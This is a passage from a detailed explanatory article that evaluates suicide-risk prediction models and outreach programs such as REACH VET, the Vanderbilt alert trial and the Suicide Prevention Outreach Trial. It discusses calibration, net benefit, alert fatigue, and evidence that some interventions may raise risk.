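PPV is an average over everyone flagged, so it can be high enough to justify a response even when many of the individual flags don't. The Mental Health Research Network's PPV of 5.4% for the top 5% of mental health visits averages 10.4% for the top 1% and only about 4% for the other flagged visits. If responding did more harm than good below a risk of 5%, a clinic that looked only at the average would respond to thousands of visits that fell below that level.

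Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend comparing thresholds by *net benefit*, which gives credit for correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false ones. The penalty follows from the break-even risk, b. In a group of patients who all have that risk, the good done by the correct flags exactly balances the harm done by the false ones. Each false flag therefore cancels b/(1 − b) of a correct flag:

net benefit = correct flags − false flags × b/(1 − b)

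With a break-even risk of 2%, for example, 49 false flags cancel out one correct flag. The table applies the formula to the Network's published rates for 100,000 mental health visits.

| Visits flagged | Attempts flagged | Net benefit if b = 0.5% | b = 2% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 104 | 100 | 86 | 4 |
| Top 5% (5,041 visits) | 271 | 247 | 174 | −259 |
| Top 25% | 490 | 367 | −10 | −2,233 |
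| All | 620 | 121 | −1,408 | −10,422 |

The best of these thresholds moves from the top quarter of visits to the top 1% as the response becomes more burdensome. At a break-even risk of 0.5%, responding to everyone would do more good than responding only to the top 1%. If the burden is small enough, a program may not need a model. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model that predicts self-harm within 30 days among people prescribed medication for opioid dependence. The model did better than screening everyone only when the break-even risk was above about 0.06%.

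Far more patients are often above the break-even risk than staff have time to help. Ross and colleagues' break-even PPV for a safety plan and calls is 0.07% for suicide deaths, only about twice the average yearly suicide rate among VHA patients. A risk cutoff near that level would give VHA's coordinators a far longer list than they have now. REACH VET instead uses a capacity cutoff. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, which fixes the length of the list however high or low their risk is.

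A capacity cutoff makes the workload predictable and depends only on how the model ranks patients. But the list stays the same length even when more patients are in danger or when those at the bottom no longer need a call. A risk cutoff treats patients with the same predicted risk alike, but the number of flags depends on the model's calibration.

A correct flag does no good if nobody has time to respond to it, so a program can flag patients above the break-even risk, starting with those at highest risk, until staff have no more time. Singh, Shah and Vickers give a method for calculating net benefit under such limits in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

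### How many alerts would clinicians get?

Few developers have looked at the workload their models would create. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no study that examined the burden of alerts or how to set a threshold that fits clinicians' work.

The Network's model is an exception. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a year of past mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, covering 1.4 million visits by about 255,000 patients. The model's accuracy held up well, with an AUC of 0.82 and a PPV of 6.4% at the 95th percentile.

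| Threshold | Median alerts per weekday, whole region | Counting only patients' first visits | Rough rate for one clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 162 | 2 | One every 4 working days |
| 99th percentile | 14 | 0 | One every 10 weeks |
| 99.5th percentile | 4 | 0 | One every 8 months |

Kline-Simon and colleagues didn't report alerts per clinician, so the last column assumes that a clinician sees eight patients a day and that alerts are spread evenly. Alerts at the lowest threshold come to about 3% of visits rather than 5%, perhaps because the cutoff scores came from the data used to build the model.

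On these figures, the alerts themselves would not be a heavy burden, even at the lowest threshold. The assessments would take more time, and clinicians who treat the most severely ill patients would have more of them to do.

Repeat visits account for nearly all of the alerts. The typical patient had 11 visits in the year, and people who come often tend to score high because the model relies on their history of diagnoses and treatment. A clinic could show an alert the first time a patient crosses the threshold and again only if the score rises sharply, but Kline-Simon and colleagues didn't estimate how many alerts that would leave. Showing alerts only at first visits would miss patients whose risk rose later in the year.

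They also note that the added work depends on how many flagged patients clinicians already know to be at risk, but they didn't measure this number. Stumbo and colleagues plan to measure part of this overlap in their trial by counting flagged patients who had skipped item 9 or denied suicidal thoughts. They expect the model to flag 4% to 5% of patients.

### Alert fatigue

Suicide alerts compete for clinicians' attention with many others from medical record software, including warnings about drug interactions and allergies and reminders about vaccines, cancer screening and blood tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which means that people pay less attention to alerts when they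 get too many.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for how this happens. Clinicians may have too much information to easily pick out the alerts that matter, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

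The results mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them. However, in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

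These comparisons between clinicians are observational, so something else about those who get many reminders may explain part of the pattern. Declining an alert can also be the right decision. Still, the finding about repeats is a reason for concern in programs like REACH VET, where most identifications are repeats. A clinician learns little new from a repeated flag, but the patient may still be in danger.

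The recent review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* discusses three proposed remedies: ranking alerts by severity, requiring clinicians to give a reason before overriding a serious alert, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a clinician is likely to ignore. So far, only single-site studies have shown that these are feasible. Suppression looks especially risky for suicide alerts because nearly all of them are false, so a system trained on clinicians' behavior could easily learn to hide the few that are correct.

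### The Vanderbilt trial

Another remedy is to make the alert less intrusive. Walsh and colleagues tested this in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics for six months starting in August 2022. Some neurology patients, including those with movement disorders or Huntington's disease, have a higher risk of suicide, but these clinics didn't screen everyone.

The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%). The medical record software randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alerts, under a waiver of patient consent. In 289 visits, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them. From the window, the clinician could open a standard suicide-risk questionnaire, choose another way to assess the patient, or decline.

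| | Pop-up | Icon | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The pop-up clearly got more attention. The rate of deciding to screen was about 11 times as high with it. Walsh and colleagues report "18-fold higher rates", but 18 is the odds ratio.

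The number of documented assessments is a better guide to what patients received. In 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians chose in the pop-up to assess the patient, they recorded no assessment. Some probably asked the questions without writing down the answers, while others may have clicked just to close the window. Even so, the pop-up group's rate of documented assessments was 22%, nearly three times the rate a year earlier, when there were no alerts.

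Clinicians assessed patients in the icon group less often than they had assessed similar patients earlier with no alert. The same clinicians saw both kinds of alert, so they may have come to treat the absence of a pop-up as a sign that a patient was safe. The clinics may also have changed between the two years. Either way, the trial is not evidence that a passive icon prompts assessments. Ranking alerts by severity has a similar problem, because clinicians may ignore the lower ranks.

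The 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of about four pop-ups each in six months, so too many suicide alerts can't be the reason they declined most of them. They may have been tired of other alerts, short of time or unconvinced by the score. They commented on only 40 of the 596 visits, mostly to note whether they had screened the patient or to report that the result was negative. In four comments, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient.

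Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a program flagged 44% of attempts beforehand, as the Network's model did, and clinicians documented an assessment for 22% of flagged patients, as they did with Vanderbilt's pop-up. They would assess fewer than one in ten of the patients who were going to attempt suicide. If the care that followed prevented 17% of attempts among the patients assessed, the program would prevent fewer than 2% of all attempts.

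### Nineteen expected attempts, none on record

The model predicted more suicide attempts than the trial recorded. The mean predicted risk of an attempt within 30 days was 3.4% in the pop-up group and 3.3% in the icon group, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 flagged patients. Walsh and colleagues found none in the records. They also found no episodes of suicidal thoughts, no psychiatric hospital stays and no emergency visits related to mental illness during those 30 days.

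Chance alone can't explain the absence of attempts. If the predictions had been accurate, the probability of seeing none would have been less than one in 100 million. The alerts can't have prevented all 19 expected attempts either, because about ten were expected in the icon group, where clinicians assessed almost nobody.

Walsh and colleagues searched diagnosis codes and charts at Vanderbilt, so they could have missed an attempt if the patient went to another hospital or never sought care. But even if only a third of attempts reached the records, about six should have appeared there, and the probability of finding none would be about one in 500.

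Poor calibration explains much more. Before the trial, Walsh and colleagues ran the model silently in Vanderbilt's hospital wards, emergency department and outpatient surgery. In the settings that didn't screen everyone, the model gave 6,517 visits a predicted risk of 2% or more, but only 29 attempts followed, a rate of 0.45%. The trial took its 2% threshold from this test, where 2% was the lower limit of the highest-risk tier. The threshold worked for ranking patients but didn't mean that at least two in 100 would attempt suicide. The refitting that improved calibration in the silent test does not seem to have carried over to the trial's scores.

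At a rate of 0.45%, the trial's 561 patients would be expected to make two or three attempts, with about an 8% chance of none. So the model's known overestimate, plus some luck, could explain why there were no attempts.

The absence of recorded suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. In the same settings of the silent test, 4.3% of visits with a predicted risk above 3.2% were followed by a record of suicidal thoughts within 30 days. Even at half that rate, about 13 of the trial's 596 visits would have been followed by such a record. Either neurology outpatients are at much lower risk than hospital patients with the same score, or neurology clinics are much less likely to record suicidal thoughts, or both. If the outpatients are at much lower risk, the model was even more poorly calibrated in these clinics than in the hospital.

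None of the 561 patients had a recorded attempt, so the true rate of recorded attempts was probably below about 0.5%, less than a sixth of the average prediction. Walsh and colleagues didn't report outcomes for visits the model didn't flag, so we can't tell from the trial whether patients with an "elevated suicide risk score" were at higher risk than other patients.

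## Whether outreach to flagged patients reduces suicide

Among patients VHA flagged between March 2017 and December 2018 for entering the top 0.1% of predicted risk, the share with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. But when McCarthy and colleagues applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before REACH VET existed, the share fell by 7 points among the patients it would have flagged, although no clinician had called them because of a score.

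### Why flagged patients improve anyway

Imagine 1,000 patients who each have a constant 10% chance of attempting suicide in any six months. About 100 of them will make an attempt in the first half of the year. If a program flags those 100, about ten of them will make an attempt in the second half. The share who make an attempt falls from 100% to 10%, even though the program hasn't changed anyone's risk.

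People selected for an extreme value tend to be closer to average at the next measurement, an effect called *regression to the mean*. REACH VET's model gives high scores to people with recent suicide attempts, psychiatric stays and emergency visits, so it often flags patients when they are at their worst. Many would improve without outreach, because the crisis passes or because the hospital stay that raised their score also led to treatment.

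A randomized trial outside suicide care shows how much a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studied a program in Camden, New Jersey, for people with frequent hospital admissions and complex medical and social problems. Its nurses and social workers made an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls per patient, far more contact than REACH VET requires. Admissions in the treatment group were 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before.

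Hospital admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group, which received ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the treatment group and 61.7% of the control group had returned to the hospital. There was some reason to expect a fall even with ordinary care, because the patients had averaged 1.75 admissions in the six months before the stay in which they enrolled, but only 0.74 in the six months before that.

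### Three subtractions

REACH VET has no randomized control group, because VHA introduced the program at all its facilities within a few months. McCarthy and colleagues instead compared four groups, 173,313 people in all. Two groups were patients who entered the top 0.1% of predicted risk at their facility, 36,604 of them in 2014–2015 and 40,816 in 2017–2018. The other two groups were patients from the same periods in the next tier down, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, which the program did not flag.

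The researchers calculated how much each patient's outcome changed from the six months before entering the tier to the six months after. They then subtracted the average change in the lower tier from the average change in the top tier. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both tiers equally, such as VHA's other suicide prevention work.

Some difference between the tiers would remain even without outreach, because top-tier patients have usually had worse crises and have more room to improve. To account for this, the researchers made a third subtraction, taking the same difference for 2014–2015 away from the one for 2017–2018. This method is called *triple differences*, and the table applies it to the share of patients with a documented attempt.

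| Change in share, in percentage points | Top 0.1% | Lower tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the program | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Difference | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The method attributes about 2 points of the 10-point fall to the program. The researchers estimated this number as the regression coefficient on a term that applies only to top-tier patients, during the program, after the flag. They counted everyone flagged, including the many patients whom no clinician reached, so the estimates describe the effect of being flagged rather than of talking to a clinician.

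The next table gives their main results for care and attempts. The first two columns of figures are changes in the top tier alone.

| Outcome over six months | Change before the program | Change during the program | Estimated effect | Adjusted for age and sex (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | +4.38 | +3.94 | +0.39 | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Psychiatric admissions per patient | −0.72 | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
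| Days with an emergency visit per patient | −0.78 | −0.88 | −0.05 | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| Share with a documented attempt | −7 points | −10 points | −2 points | −5 points (−6 to −3) |

A before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 0.77 psychiatric admissions per patient. The triple-differences estimate of the program's effect is a reduction of less than 0.1 per patient, so about nine-tenths of the fall would have happened anyway.

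The estimated gain in completed appointments depends entirely on the comparison group, the lower-tier patients. Top-tier patients' appointments rose less during the program than before it. The estimate is positive because the rise among lower-tier patients shrank more, from 2.4 appointments to 1.5.

The share of appointments that flagged patients missed was also about 1 percentage point lower, but McCarthy and colleagues found no clear change in the number of outpatient mental health visits. Among top-tier patients with no safety plan in the previous two years, the share who got one within six months rose from 12.8% before the program to 16.8% during it, while the share in the lower tier barely changed. The program's estimated effect was 3.6 percentage points before adjustment and 7.7 after adjustment.

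### How far to trust the fall in attempts

McCarthy and colleagues emphasize the adjusted estimate for attempts, an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points. This means that out of every 100 patients flagged, five fewer had a documented attempt within six months. The National Institute of Mental Health's news summary of the evaluation, *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, describes this as a "5% reduction in documented suicide attempts". Most readers would take that as a relative reduction, meaning that the program prevented one attempt in 20, which would probably be a much smaller effect.

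An absolute reduction of 5 points would be surprisingly large. Safety planning and follow-up calls prevented 17% of attempts in the emergency department trials behind the cost-effectiveness simulation discussed earlier. Outreach that effective would prevent five attempts per 100 patients only if about 29 of them would otherwise attempt suicide within six months. A 2-point reduction would require only about 12. Clinicians also failed to reach many of the flagged patients in these years, so a 5-point reduction overall would require an even larger effect on those they did reach.

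Adjusting for age and sex more than doubled the estimate, which is also odd because the two top-tier groups were similar in both. Their mean ages were 49.4 and 49.8, and 94% and 93% were men. The method also compares each patient with themselves six months earlier, so fixed traits such as sex should mostly cancel out.

Other adjusted results look odd too. Adjustment also doubled the estimate for new safety plans, and it made the confidence interval for deaths from all causes about 30 times narrower. Adjusting for patients' age and sex could not add that much precision.

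One possible explanation for all of these changes is that a calculation left out patients' age. Statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes usually estimate ratios, which software then converts into percentage points for a patient of a given age and sex. Without an age, the software would in effect have used a patient aged zero. Extrapolated that far, the model would predict too many attempts and safety plans, and almost no deaths. This is a guess, but if it is right, 2 points is the better estimate for the patients VHA actually flags.

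Even the 2-point figure assumes that, without the program, the gap between the two tiers would have changed by the same amount in both periods. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. McCarthy and colleagues checked the four six-month periods before patients entered a tier. Two-group comparisons failed for every outcome except the appointment measures, so the researchers used triple differences.

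In the triple-difference analysis, the earlier trends still differed significantly for every outcome except the appointment measures. The researchers say these differences were close to zero, and in a sample this large even trivial differences can be statistically significant. But an effect of 2 points is also small, so a modest difference in trends could account for much of it.

The published figures also allow a rough check on where the extra fall came from. Each patient's change on this measure is −1, 0 or +1, so the average and standard deviation together determine how many patients improved and how many worsened.

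| Top-tier patients with a documented attempt | Before the program | During the program |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the six months before entering the tier | about 9.5% | about 12% |
| Only in the six months after | about 2.5% | about 2% |

Most of the extra fall comes from the first row. Outreach could increase that number by preventing repeat attempts among people who had recently made one. But the number would also go up if more patients in 2017–2018 had a recorded attempt before they were flagged, which outreach can't affect. For example, VHA staff may have become better at reporting attempts. The lower tier corrects for this only partly, because fewer of its patients have attempts to report.

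McCarthy and colleagues point out that clinicians who pay closer attention to flagged patients may hear about more of their attempts, which would hide some of the program's benefit. Without a count of attempts that doesn't depend on VHA staff, it's hard to know whether this bias is larger than the one in the other direction. The evaluation is some evidence that REACH VET slightly reduced attempts, but it is much weaker evidence than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

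### Deaths by suicide

Death records avoid most of these recording problems. Nobody in the study could have died in the six months before being flagged, so McCarthy and colleagues compared only deaths afterward, using two subtractions instead of three. Data on causes of death ran through 2018, so the cause-of-death analysis included only people flagged by June of that year.

| Suicides within six months | Top 0.1% | Lower tier |
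|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) |
| During the program | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) |

The suicide rate rose slightly in the top tier and fell slightly in the lower one. The adjusted estimate was seven more suicides per 10,000 flagged patients, with a confidence interval from six fewer to 19 more. Before the program, the rate in the top tier was 25 per 10,000.

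The trouble is the small number of deaths. If outreach had prevented 10% of suicides, about nine fewer flagged patients would have died. Chance alone typically moves a count of 84 by about nine, the square root of 84, and the other three counts vary as well. The standard error of the comparison, on a logarithmic scale, is roughly

√(1/84 + 1/60 + 1/92 + 1/86) ≈ 0.23

With an error that large, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if REACH VET prevented nearly half of the suicides among flagged patients.

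Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, 2025) repeated the analysis with more patients and longer follow-up. They added patients who entered either tier up to June 2021, bringing the total to 266,246 observations, and used death certificates through the end of that year. They reported hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which deaths occur in two groups.

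| Follow-up | Observations | Suicides | Top tier vs. lower tier, before the program | During the program | Program's hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 266,246 | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83–1.69) |
| 12 months | 247,481 | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94–1.67) |
| 24 months | 178,048 | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |

The last column is the ratio of the two before it. At six months, the suicide rate in the top tier was 1.40 times the lower tier's before the program and 1.65 times during it, which gives a ratio of 1.18 (1.65 divided by 1.40). A hazard ratio below 1 in that column would mean that top-tier patients did better, relative to the lower tier, after the program began. All three intervals include 1, so the study found no effect on suicide. It also found no effect on deaths from all causes or from external causes.

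Dent and colleagues found no effect on suicide, but their results don't rule one out. The 24-month interval runs from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. Preventing a quarter of suicides among flagged patients would be a remarkable success, and that result lies well inside the interval. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide over 12 months, more than five times as many as they had. Their data covered a little over six years of patients who were flagged or would have been, so at that pace VHA would need more than 30 years to collect enough.

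The earlier evaluation gave a lower estimate of at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction over six months. But that estimate came from a formula for comparing two groups, and a study comparing four groups needs more people because the chance variation in all four adds up.

The width of the published intervals shows that the newer study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the program prevented about a third of suicides or more. If outreach reduced suicides by 17%, the same as the reduction in attempts in the emergency department trials, the 12-month analysis would have had about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result.

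The results do suggest, though, that REACH VET did not have a large benefit. If it had halved suicides among flagged patients, both studies would probably have shown it. The 12-month interval excludes a reduction of more than 6%, but that limit is unreliable. The interval accounts for chance but not for differences in how the two tiers' risks were changing, and Dent and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have fully adjusted for such differences.

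Low participation in the program's early months also cannot fully explain the result, because the newer study includes later years, when clinicians reached most flagged patients.

The hazard ratios above 1 at six and 12 months are not good evidence of harm, for the same reason that the 24-month ratio is not good evidence of benefit. But harm is possible. In a VHA trial, mandatory case reviews for high-risk patients on opioids increased the odds of death among those newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, according to *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

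Dent and colleagues suggest that a program might reduce attempts but not deaths because outreach may work less well for people who die by suicide. They are, on average, older than people who survive an attempt, more often male, and more likely to have other illnesses. This is plausible, but the data don't yet require this explanation. The same results would appear if the program reduced attempts slightly, the estimate of attempts was biased, and there were too few deaths to measure an effect.

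VHA also could not tell whether outreach works by watching its overall suicide rate. In the 2018 data from Harris and colleagues, suicides averaged 179 a month. Preventing every suicide among flagged patients would have lowered that total by only three or four, well within its normal variation.

### A randomized trial in three health systems

Stumbo and colleagues describe a more direct test, though of a different program. The trial uses the Mental Health Research Network's model in more than 50 mental health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health in Detroit, and HealthPartners in Minnesota. The researchers planned to include about 395,000 patients and more than a million visits over two and a half years.

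The trial has a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every clinic eventually uses the model, starting at a randomly assigned time. The clinics begin with usual care and switch to the model in up to three waves, three to six months apart.

| | Baseline | After first switch | After second switch | After third switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 clinics | Usual care | Model | Model | Model |
| Wave 2 clinics | Usual care | Usual care | Model | Model |
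| Wave 3 clinics | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Model |

Between the first clinic's switch and the last clinic's, the researchers can compare clinics that use the model with clinics that don't yet, and each clinic with its own earlier record. Because more clinics use the model as time goes on, the analysis has to adjust for the date, or a general rise or fall in suicide attempts would look like an effect of the model. The analysis also leaves out the months when each clinic was training its staff.

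This design deals with regression to the mean much better than VHA's evaluation could. Patients in clinics still waiting for the model also come in at bad moments and improve afterward, and random assignment means those clinics should not differ systematically from the others. Stumbo and colleagues concede that a trial in which some clinics never got the model would be more rigorous, but health system leaders did not want to delay it at any clinic longer than necessary.

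The main outcome is the number of fatal and nonfatal suicide attempts per 1,000 visits in the following 90 or 180 days. Statistical power is a problem here too. Stumbo and colleagues calculate that the trial has more than an 80% chance of detecting an absolute difference of 1.5 percentage points, but they expect an attempt after only 0.6% of visits, so the rate cannot fall by that much.

The calculation makes more sense if it refers only to flagged visits. About 5.4% of those preceded an attempt in the Network's original data, so a fall of 1.5 points would mean preventing more than a quarter of the attempts. With the model's sensitivity of 44% and care that prevents 17% of flagged patients' attempts, the rate across all visits would likely fall only from 0.6% to about 0.56%, even if clinicians assessed every flagged patient.

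The three health systems in the trial already screened patients for suicide risk and offered safety plans, follow-up contacts and cognitive behavioral therapy. The trial therefore measures what a model adds to unusually thorough care. Clinics that do less might benefit more, provided they have care to offer the patients they flag.

The trial may show more clearly how flagging patients affects their care than how it affects suicide attempts. The researchers are measuring how many more patients get a risk assessment, how soon patients return for care, and how many keep up with psychotherapy. These events are far more common than attempts, so the trial can detect smaller changes in them. If assessments do not increase, the model will have had little chance of preventing attempts.

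The trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces, gives January 1, 2026, as the completion date. The investigators do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

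## How the response to a flag can cause harm

At REACH VET's monthly PPV of 0.054%, clinicians would have to call about 18,500 flagged patients to prevent one death, if the calls prevented 10% of suicides. If one call in 18,500 led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, the program would save no lives on balance.

Very few flagged patients can benefit from the call in this way, but the call could harm any of them. A harm one hundredth as bad as a death would cancel the benefit once one flagged patient in 185 experienced it.

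This example is harsh because it counts only suicides in the first month. For attempts and deaths together, where the PPV is 5.2%, the same 10% reduction would prevent one event for about every 190 calls, which leaves much more room for side effects. Still, nobody can assume that a response is safe because it is inexpensive and well meant. VHA flags patients about 75,000 times a year, so the call in the example would prevent about four deaths a year. An effect of that size would be hard to find in VHA's records, whether the program prevented four deaths or caused them.

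### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

Nonfatal self-harm is much more common than suicide, so a trial that counts both can detect harm with far fewer patients than one that counts only suicides. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two inexpensive outreach programs in four US health systems. The trial used a questionnaire rather than a model to identify patients. Between March 2015 and September 2018, it enrolled 18,882 adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" to item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.

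Software randomly assigned these patients to usual care or to an offer of one of the programs. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers did not contact the usual-care group. They counted each patient in the assigned group, whether or not the patient took up the offer. The trial therefore tested the effect of offering a program to everyone flagged, which is the decision a health system faces.

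In the first program, care management, a care manager regularly messaged patients through their online medical record. The manager asked structured questions about suicide risk, recommended follow-up care based on the answers, and passed the recommendations to the patient's clinicians. The second program was a website that taught four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), an intensive treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, "opposite action" and paced breathing. A coach sent messages encouraging patients to practice them. Both programs lasted up to a year and supplemented ordinary care.

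| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after nine months | – | 17% | 2% |
| Self-harm within 18 months | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio vs. usual care (97.5% CI) | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |
| Hazard ratio for death or hospitalization from self-harm | – | 1.03 (0.71–1.51) | 1.34 (0.94–1.91) |

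The percentages are higher than simple division would give, presumably because they allow for patients who left the health system early. Of the 540 people who harmed themselves, 45 died.

Neither program reduced self-harm. Patients offered skills training harmed themselves at a 29% higher rate than patients in usual care, or about one extra person for every 120 offered it.

The interval only narrowly excludes no effect, and the estimate may be too high. If the program affected only the 39% who used it, the estimate implies that it led about two in every 100 of them to harm themselves, which would be a large effect for a few videos and messages.

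A difference in recording could also produce this result. Patients in touch with a coach might be more willing to seek care after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. Simon and Shortreed's talk *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (2021) describes two checks they had planned for this. One counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which patients have less choice about reporting. The hazard ratio was 1.34, so recording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although the interval includes 1. The other check added injuries and poisonings that might have been self-harm, and the ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97–1.41). The fall could mean that patients in the program disclosed more, or that unrelated accidents diluted the comparison.

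An ethics committee had ruled that the trial's interim analyses could not include outcomes for patients who actively refused a program. These patients were later found to have the lowest risk, so leaving them out made both programs look more dangerous than they were. The last interim analysis crossed the threshold for a sign of harm. After programmers added the missing patients, the result fell back below the threshold, and the safety board let the trial continue. Simon and Shortreed concluded that safety monitoring should include everyone randomized.

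### Why might an offer of help do harm?

Simon and colleagues suggest that some patients may have found the limited help disappointing and "become more discouraged", as quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. Their evidence is that risk varied with participation. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that patients who tried a program and stopped within three months had the highest risk. Those who never replied or continued for longer had intermediate risk.

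This pattern fits the main result, because about 26% of the skills group started and stopped within three months, compared with 5% of the care management group. But patients chose whether to stop, and those whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely both to look for help and to give up on it.

All three groups used other mental health services about equally, so patients did not give up therapy for the website. The skills themselves are not an obvious cause either. *DBT for High Suicide Risk in Individuals with BPD* (Linehan, 2015) compared versions of DBT delivered by trained therapists and found that those with skills training worked better than the one without it. The review *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* includes a trial in which 49% of adolescents who received DBT had stopped harming themselves at follow-up, compared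 with 30% of those who received another therapy. Those patients had agreed to treatment and had a therapist who could see how they were responding. Simon, who led the website trial, thinks this was the important difference. His team got no feedback from patients, so it could not tell when its messages were unwelcome.

Simon and colleagues write that their findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds*, 2022). They tested two scaled-down programs, delivered mostly by message, in health systems where patients already had access to specialists. A call from a clinician who knows the patient, as in REACH VET, might work quite differently.

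A more accurate model can't make up for a response that raises risk. If skills training multiplies everyone's risk by 1.29, it adds the most risk for patients whose risk is already highest, so a more accurate model would direct the training to the patients it harms most. In the trial, the training's relative effect was about the same at low and high predicted risk, although the estimates were imprecise.

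Other brief programs may help some patients and harm others. The systematic review *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* includes a trial by Bennewith and colleagues in people who had recently harmed themselves. The intervention cut the odds of another episode by 43% among patients with an earlier history of self-harm and raised them by 32% among patients without one. If this pattern were general, it would be a good argument for accurate flags, because the harm would fall on people at lower risk. But the pattern did not appear in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, where skills training looked slightly worse for patients who had recently harmed themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

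### Involuntary hospitalization

Patients can't ignore involuntary hospitalization the way they can ignore a message. It keeps them away from danger and gives doctors time to treat them, but its supporters and critics have argued about it for decades with little good evidence. Researchers can't ethically assign people to it at random, and comparing patients who were hospitalized with those who weren't is misleading because doctors hospitalize the patients who worry them most.

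Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem by using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there appears dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness, a relative, police officer or clinician can start the evaluation process. Police take the person to an emergency department, where one physician decides whether to hold them for up to five days. A magistrate can extend the stay. The study covers 16,630 evaluations between 2014 and 2023, in which physicians hospitalized 78% of the patients.

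The share of patients a physician hospitalizes ranges from 64% at the 5th percentile of physicians to 93% at the 95th. Within a shift, the next free physician takes the next case, so chance largely determines which physician a patient sees.

If these two physicians each saw 100 similar patients, the stricter one would hospitalize 29 more. If the stricter physician's patients also had 0.29 more deaths per 100, and hospitalization were the only relevant difference, the 29 extra hospitalizations would have to account for those deaths. Dividing 0.29 by 29 gives one extra death per 100 people hospitalized. Emanuel and colleagues made this comparison across 424 physicians, comparing only those with the same hospital and shift pattern.

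| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalized | Increase, in percentage points (approximate 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Violent crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

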